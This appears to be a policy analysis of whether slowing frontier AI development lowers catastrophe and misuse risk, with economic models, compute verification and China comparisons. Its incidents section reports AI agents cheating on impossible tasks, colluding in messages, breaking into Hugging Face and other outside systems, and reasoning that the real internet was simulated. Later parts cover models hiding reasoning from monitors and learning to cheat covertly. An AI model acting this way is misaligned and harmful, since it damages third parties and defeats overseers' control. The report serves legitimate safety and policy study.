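The results depend much more on whether early safety knowledge still works on later AI. If half of it becomes obsolete, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69. A regulator then couldn't rely on learn-then-replay to keep both promises, even if the AI Futures Project's judgments were right.

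In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research guesses that the risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent if the world has about ten years for safety work, and 75 percent if companies make almost no effort on safety. His plans differ in political will as well as time, so the gap isn't all due to delay. Still, his figures suggest that Gan's large effects are not unusual among people who worry about misaligned AI.

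Gan makes several simplifying assumptions that could change the answer. The company always obeys the rule. The rival appears only as a deadline, so the model doesn't count any danger from the rival's AI. The danger also ends when the company reaches expert-level AI, as it might if that AI remained under control and helped to align its successors. If the danger continues, late safety research becomes more valuable and the ceiling lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10.5.

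Service losses are also a narrow measure of what people give up. They exclude the deaths from ageing and disease that Bostrom counts against delay, and Gan doesn't try to weigh lost services against the risk of catastrophe.

Better evidence about safety productivity would be valuable even if productivity itself stayed the same. A regulator that can rule out only values below 0.69 has to impose the 13 percent loss on customers. One that can rule out all values below the fitted value can make the same two promises with a loss of 4.1 percent. But researchers would have to measure how much their work lowers the danger of systems that don't exist yet, and Kokotajlo's worry also applies here. If an AI can hide its aims during tests, *S* may be much smaller than the tests suggest.

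## Evidence on whether extra time produces safer AI

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so Gan had to infer a figure from the AI Futures Project's guesses. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, change something, and run the test again. The result is evidence about the real danger only if the test resembles the situations that matter and the fix still works on the next, more capable model.

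Much of the best evidence comes from a few failures in 2026, in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators studied these failures closely. They support a slowdown if the companies needed more time to prevent them, but the case for one is weaker if the companies only needed to take more care.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them.

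Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents had already worked out the flags by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's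 scorer didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop it.

According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected. Amodei considers the incident a serious warning but accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

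OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, tightened some controls and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI didn't notice the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

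Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the training or testing if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

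### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. A fourth was found in August, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

The task resembled OpenAI's. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, and was told it had no internet access. But a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Each run used a single agent, which worked for 10 to 34 hours.

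| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, having concluded that the internet was a replica | It stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
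| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth when it reported it |

At first Anthropic treated these mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but closer study changed its view. According to thezvi, Anthropic had told Congress that misconfiguration was the best explanation and later withdrew that statement.

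Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when shown it without the rest of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found the models reckless, meaning they kept pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

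Experiments like these support Amodei's claim that researchers can now learn from the models themselves. Researchers also have many cases to study. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### More time or more care?

More care would probably have prevented most of the damage from these incidents, without any new science. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

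OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

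Disconnecting the models won't always be possible either, because customers want agents that can use the internet. The models will therefore sometimes have to behave well without the protection of a disconnected test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both a security failure and problems with the models' alignment.

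OpenAI says its repairs significantly delayed its frontier research, so a company that was rushing may have to slow down to be careful. But a law that slowed development wouldn't by itself have made the on-call staff stop the test in June.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October, blames the culture at AI companies. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that people need to look deeper than particular rules or laws. If he is right, an extra year with the same habits might achieve much less than Amodei hopes.

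### What changes in training have achieved

Anthropic has some evidence that its newer models behave better. It built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, a faulty exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent.

A fall from 80 to 30 percent removes about 62 percent of the bad behaviour. If the danger of catastrophe had fallen by the same proportion, the improvement would be worth almost as much as the year's pause in Gan's central example, which removed 64 percent of the later hazard, but that is a very optimistic assumption. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did unusually badly on such tests, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal. The newer models also differed from it in many ways besides their safety training.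 They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do to a real company.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Researchers gave the model more practice tasks designed to teach good behaviour during reinforcement learning, and it then showed less biased reasoning on a test they had kept out of training. This is evidence that safety work can reduce a particular fault, and that the improvement carries over to some new cases. But the researchers found no single cause of the fault, and their tests before release hadn't shown how serious it was.

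A lower rate of observed cheating can also mean that a model has learned to hide it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training models on human feedback, describes this problem in a series of lectures. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and no proposed fix is reliable yet, according to the summary of Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He still thinks developers should probably slow down now, partly because companies and governments need time to build the security and oversight that would let them stop later. He thinks this would be useful even if alignment research went badly.

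### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers could trust their tests more if they could see the reasoning that a model does not write down. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, first hoped to identify each part of a model and explain what it does, but this proved difficult. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and for practical work such as lie detection the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

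A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied.

1. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description.
2. The second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
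3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This bears directly on Kokotajlo's worry about models that behave well only when someone is watching. AI agents with access to the method also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But the method's training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

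Anthropic now uses interpretability tools in the monitors on its working systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). An extra year or two would suit these shorter projects, but it might not produce the full understanding researchers once hoped for.

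Some researchers are more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that most neurons in large language models have one main job. He estimated that this was true of about 90 percent of the units he counted in one model. Some people at OpenAI hailed the finding as a historic advance. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi thinks the finding is important but that it doesn't mean researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

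Many monitors rely on reading a model's written reasoning, an older method that is becoming less useful with newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gan's results depended heavily on early safety knowledge still working on later AI, and these findings suggest that some of it may not. They are also a reason to slow capability progress itself, since researchers would have longer to replace a method before it stopped working.

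### Why METR thinks the present risk is low

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misalignment in the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the summer of 2026, Anthropic rated it "low". The two reports cover different models, so the change is only a rough sign of the direction of the risk.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's 2026 risk rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's analysis "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there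 was one. Examples that the company withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

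METR's reasoning supports slowing capability progress, because it attributes the low risk mainly to the models' limited capability. It gives much less support to the idea that safety research has made them safe. This protection may not last long. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's separate analysis of the risks from automated research, this time with much more access to internal information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

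### Whether companies would spend the time on safety

Extra time helps only if somebody uses it for safety work, and in Gan's model a pause did far more good when the spare compute went to that work. Gan's main scenario assumes a 5 percent share for safety research, but companies have said little about how they divide their staff and compute now. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to safety, without giving the fraction. OpenAI says it moved staff to safety after the Hugging Face attack and is investing significantly more compute in monitoring, but its account of the changes gives no numbers for either.

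Critics doubt that companies would use extra time well. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin points to Anthropic's heavy use of internal compute to speed up AI research, and to its deals for $500 billion of computing power. In the exchange reproduced by thezvi, Amodei replies that these are ordinary business and predate the call for pacing. He argues that a company at the frontier has far more influence over the industry's safety practices. That may be true, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to keep putting compute into capability.

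Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies to Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. An AI company under similar pressure could use a slowdown to prepare its next advance.

Anthropic's speed shows why the doubt is reasonable. When Amodei called for a slowdown, METR was midway through the assessment that found the company moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company removed much of the detail about what was driving the acceleration, partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic's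 safety work is growing as fast as the rest of its work.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check how much compute and staff time goes to safety, if the companies gave them the records. They would first need to decide how to count work that makes a model both safer and a better product, such as teaching it to report a broken task instead of cheating.

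## Whether a slowdown would hold: rivals, growing compute and verification

AI companies could agree to a slowdown without capability progress slowing much. Rival companies or countries might keep going, chips might accumulate during a pause and make progress jump afterwards, or somebody might cheat. A government would need to know how fast capabilities are improving now to notice any of this.

### Measuring the speed of AI progress

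The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. They think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

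The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

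METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, up to 12 times, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these as very weak evidence. One person can write code much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

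The index could overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

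Other evidence is mixed on how much has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites OpenAI's own data showing that the length of research tasks its agents could reliably finish grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Both could be right, since a company's models can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers and slowly at messy ones. A regulator would have to decide which kind of progress a slowdown should target.

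### Why compute thresholds can miss the frontier

Pretraining loss, another measure of progress, shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI says the improvement sped up sharply in 2026.

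OpenAI attributes most of its acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. METR thinks help from AI explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so the two companies may have sped up for different reasons. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it.

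In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come more from better algorithms than from additional compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

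A law that applied only above a fixed training compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of those models, and it would miss more over time as training methods improved. If, for example, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more small developers.

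This would weaken limits on a company's total research compute less, because researchers use many chips for experiments that aren't counted in the final training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute could therefore slow a company even if all its finished models fell below a training threshold.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as replacing monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models.

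| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat. He would combine capability scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This seems sensible for a domestic regulator with access to the companies, but it would be much harder to write into a treaty because each measure requires inspectors to see something a company would rather keep secret.

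### Rival companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three identical companies that each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stood to gain.

When one of the three companies considers waiting another month, it weighs the reduction in danger against what it would lose by arriving later. It counts only the danger to itself, about a third of the danger to the industry, but bears the whole loss of ground to its rivals. If all three wait together, none loses ground, and together they count all the danger to the industry.

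Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company and maximises their combined gains. When the companies race, they get from automated coding to expert-level AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance. The calculation excludes the public's losses, so the companies would want this slower pace for their own sake.

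The 69 months shouldn't be taken too literally. By Gan's formula, the companies would spend only about 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research, instead of 50 percent, so the common rule is close to a halt. The companies would still finish because their compute would double every six months throughout, growing roughly 2,900-fold, but it is hard to see who would pay for that many chips.

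Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that racing companies choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The model is therefore not independent evidence that competition makes them go that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of competition leads them to choose 50 percent.

The more useful finding is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. This supports Amodei's preference for a rule that binds everyone. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75 to about 54 percent, still far above the figure under the common rule.

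Gan reports a result from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each company also races harder when there are more of them, provided the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. So a government could slow the race by letting companies merge, but it would then have fewer and more powerful companies to supervise.

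In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also described by Gan, two companies facing a shared danger choose how fast to advance. They can keep racing indefinitely only when the danger is low. A slower pace is harder to sustain if they can conceal their capabilities.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead over China vary less than one would expect from the political argument. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. That is within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months and roughly in line with Amodei's figure.

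A common way to estimate America's lead over China in AI is to find the best Chinese model's score on a set of benchmarks, then look up when an American model first scored as well. If that was six months earlier, the estimated lead is six months. The method relies mainly on released models, so it can miss any further lead American companies have in unreleased ones. It also doesn't measure how long China would take to catch up if America stopped.

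Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. They can train on an American model's answers (distillation), copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, read published research or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind, about seven months further behind than it is now.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an equation to show why a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than the usual estimate implies. The follower's progress each month is

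own research + 0.106 × the remaining gap.

The second part is what the follower learns from the leader. When the gap is at its initial 0.0585, on the capability scale from 0 to 1, the follower gains about 0.0062 a month from learning and about 0.0014 from its own research. It takes 12 months to close the gap, compared with under eight at that initial speed, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Its own research speeds up, but not enough to make up the difference. Gan chose the numbers to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgments of six and 12 months, so the results don't independently confirm those judgments.

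ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could pace its companies without an agreement and probably keep its lead, though limits on compute would shrink that lead. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. In Gan's model of competing companies, halving research compute from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an 18-month timeline to only about 22 months. If American companies instead delayed the release of finished models by six months, China would have six months' less new material to copy, and the American lead inside the laboratories might even grow.

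Keeping the lead doesn't guarantee a safer world. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader that obeys a safety rule while the follower races. Capping monthly risk or requiring companies to use older models for AI research reduces the chance of catastrophe in the leading country but raises it worldwide. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up by building its own highly capable AI. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, which makes this result more likely. Still, the result is a good reason to judge a domestic rule partly by its effect on foreign development.

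### Chips that pile up during a pause

Bostrom warned that chips could accumulate during a pause and make progress jump when the pause ended. In Gan's model, a company's compute quadruples during a year's pause, so research goes twice as fast when it restarts. A company that pauses at the beginning then needs about 11 months of development to reach expert-level AI instead of 18, so the year's pause delays it by only about five months.

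In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that a year's pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything about safety, provided it begins before month 12.8 of the full-speed schedule. A later pause raises the risk.

Working through Gan's equations gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause and about 70 percent if a year-long pause begins at once. The early pause lowers the risk because the company spends the year with a fairly safe AI and then spends less time at each dangerous level. If the pause begins in month 15, the chance rises to about 83 percent, because the company spends the year with an AI that is already dangerous and the time saved afterwards doesn't make up for this. The earlier calculation for an immediate pause in which nobody learned anything gave 76 percent because it kept compute constant.

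The decisive assumption is that the step hazard depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. A sudden jump then carries no more step hazard than a gradual climb of the same size, and less state hazard. If the danger of each unit of progress instead rises in proportion to the speed, the same immediate pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent, because the company advances faster after it restarts.

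There is good reason to doubt Gan's assumption, because engineers who move from one model to the next in weeks have less time to notice and fix a fault before they build on it. Even at the present pace, OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. A pause is therefore risky if researchers learn nothing from it, but it can still reduce the danger if they learn enough about safety.

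A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting the share of compute used for capability research after the restart, as in learn-then-replay. It would have to enforce that limit just when the company had the most unused chips. It could instead slow chip production during the pause, which would reduce the temptation but harm customers who wanted chips for other work.

### How an agreement weakens with time

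Growing compute also makes a treaty harder to maintain. Suppose the leader and a follower six months behind both stop at an agreed level but keep buying chips. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and respond, a period called the response window.

The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but the follower could close it faster as it adds chips. Closing it would take 12 months at the start of the pause, about 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The leader therefore has to detect cheating sooner, which requires more monitoring and places a greater burden on both sides.

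In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models how long two countries would gain enough from a pause agreement to justify the cost of monitoring it. In the main example, they do until month 18.9 of the pause, when the response window falls below 6.89 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last until month 25.5. It can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation isn't worthwhile even at the start.

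Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than any of these. That doesn't prove the plan would fail, because Gan assumes how much each country values winning and avoiding catastrophe, and nobody knows the real values. Gan also assumes that if the leader cheated, it would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, however long the pause had lasted. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement becomes unworkable sooner. Even when both countries would gain from cooperating, each may race because it expects the other to.

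Limiting chips would help a great deal. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months and nothing else changed, the response window would take at least twice as long to shrink to its critical length. But secret improvements in algorithms would still shorten the window, so even a complete freeze on chips would be an imperfect solution, given Kaplan's account of recent progress.

A follower with as much compute as the leader also catches up sooner, in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of advanced chips therefore makes an agreement easier for the United States to verify. This gives the United States some reason to keep its export controls while it negotiates, although China might refuse to negotiate on those terms.

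### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories and compare the totals with what each country declares. They could visit data centres and confirm that large training runs take place only in approved ones. Plan A relies on all of these measures. Smuggled chips may not appear in any official inventory, so inspecting only the declared sites wouldn't be enough.

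A hidden project might not need a very large share of the world's chips. An Nvidia H100 might manage roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If better algorithms cut the run to a tenth of that size, it would take about 2,900 chips over the same period and be easier to hide. A whole project would need more chips, since researchers also run experiments.

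Checking what people do with declared chips is harder, because a data centre may run a model for customers during the day and use the same chips for research at night. Reinforcement learning can also look a lot like serving customers, since the model spends much of its time producing answers. Inspectors would probably need software records or technical staff inside the data centre to tell the difference.

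Ideas are the hardest to control. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper or test it on a small model, then save it until the pause ends or take it to a secret project. Plan A would make research public so that others could notice suspicious work, but nobody can force a researcher to publish an idea that nobody else knows about.

The inspectors' task also depends on the rule. For a complete pause, they need evidence that no one is using compute to improve frontier models. Rules that would let a company advance whenever it was safe, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, are the hardest to verify because inspectors have to measure the danger itself.

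Companies could help with verification by publishing regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Embedded evaluators would check the figures. If competitors published comparable ones, a regulator could notice when one company suddenly moved chips from serving customers to research.

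METR's study suggests how much even a cooperative inspection can miss. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic at the company's invitation and met frequently with two of its best-informed researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic still withheld information it considered too sensitive. Chinese inspectors at a company in California, or American inspectors at one in Shenzhen, would probably see much less.

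Rivals may resist inspection even when both intend to comply. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns where a country keeps its most advanced chips also learns what to attack in a war. Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources spent on inspection, so an agreement with a low monitoring cost in the model could still be unacceptable to the military.

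## Whether slower progress reduces misuse

Even if every leading laboratory slowed down, this could do little to reduce misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack only needs access to a model good enough for the job, which need not be the newest.

The risk of misuse depends on when a dangerous capability reaches people who would misuse it, and whether defences are ready by then. The defenders' window is the time between the capability's first appearance, when few people have access to it, and its wide availability. During that time, for example, software companies can repair flaws and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Slower progress at the frontier reduces misuse only if it delays wide availability or lengthens the window.

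### How a slowdown changes the dates

Suppose the leading company is 12 months away from a model that can break into hospital networks on its own, and open-weight developers are six months behind, so anyone can download such a model in month 18. The table shows what happens if the leader halves its speed.

| What the followers do | Leader has the capability | Anyone can download it | Defenders' window |
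|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown by anyone | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Stay six months behind the slower leader | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Slow to three quarters of their old speed | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Continue at their old speed | Month 24 | Month 18 | None |

If followers progress mainly by copying the leader, slowing the leader slows them too. A one-year delay by the leader then gives everyone another year before dangerous capabilities spread, but it doesn't lengthen the time between the leader developing them and followers catching up.

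If the followers can keep up their old speed on their own, the slowdown does not delay misuse. They catch up with the leader in month 12 and then pass it. By month 18 the capability is free to download, six months before the leader has it, so no careful company can share it with defenders first.

Followers who slow to three quarters of their old speed need 24 months to do 18 months' work, and arrive at the same time as the leader. The public is safe for six months longer than it would be without a slowdown, but defenders lose their head start.

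Followers probably depend on the leader for some of their progress, but not all of it. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American help, instead of six or seven, which suggests that followers rely on the leader a lot. But they also do their own work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which a company can do without a better American model to copy.

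### How far behind open-weight models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it. Some of those tasks need more than ten years' experience.

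AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may fail to follow a long plan even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended real network.

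Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several similar estimates, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives another from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
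| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 months |
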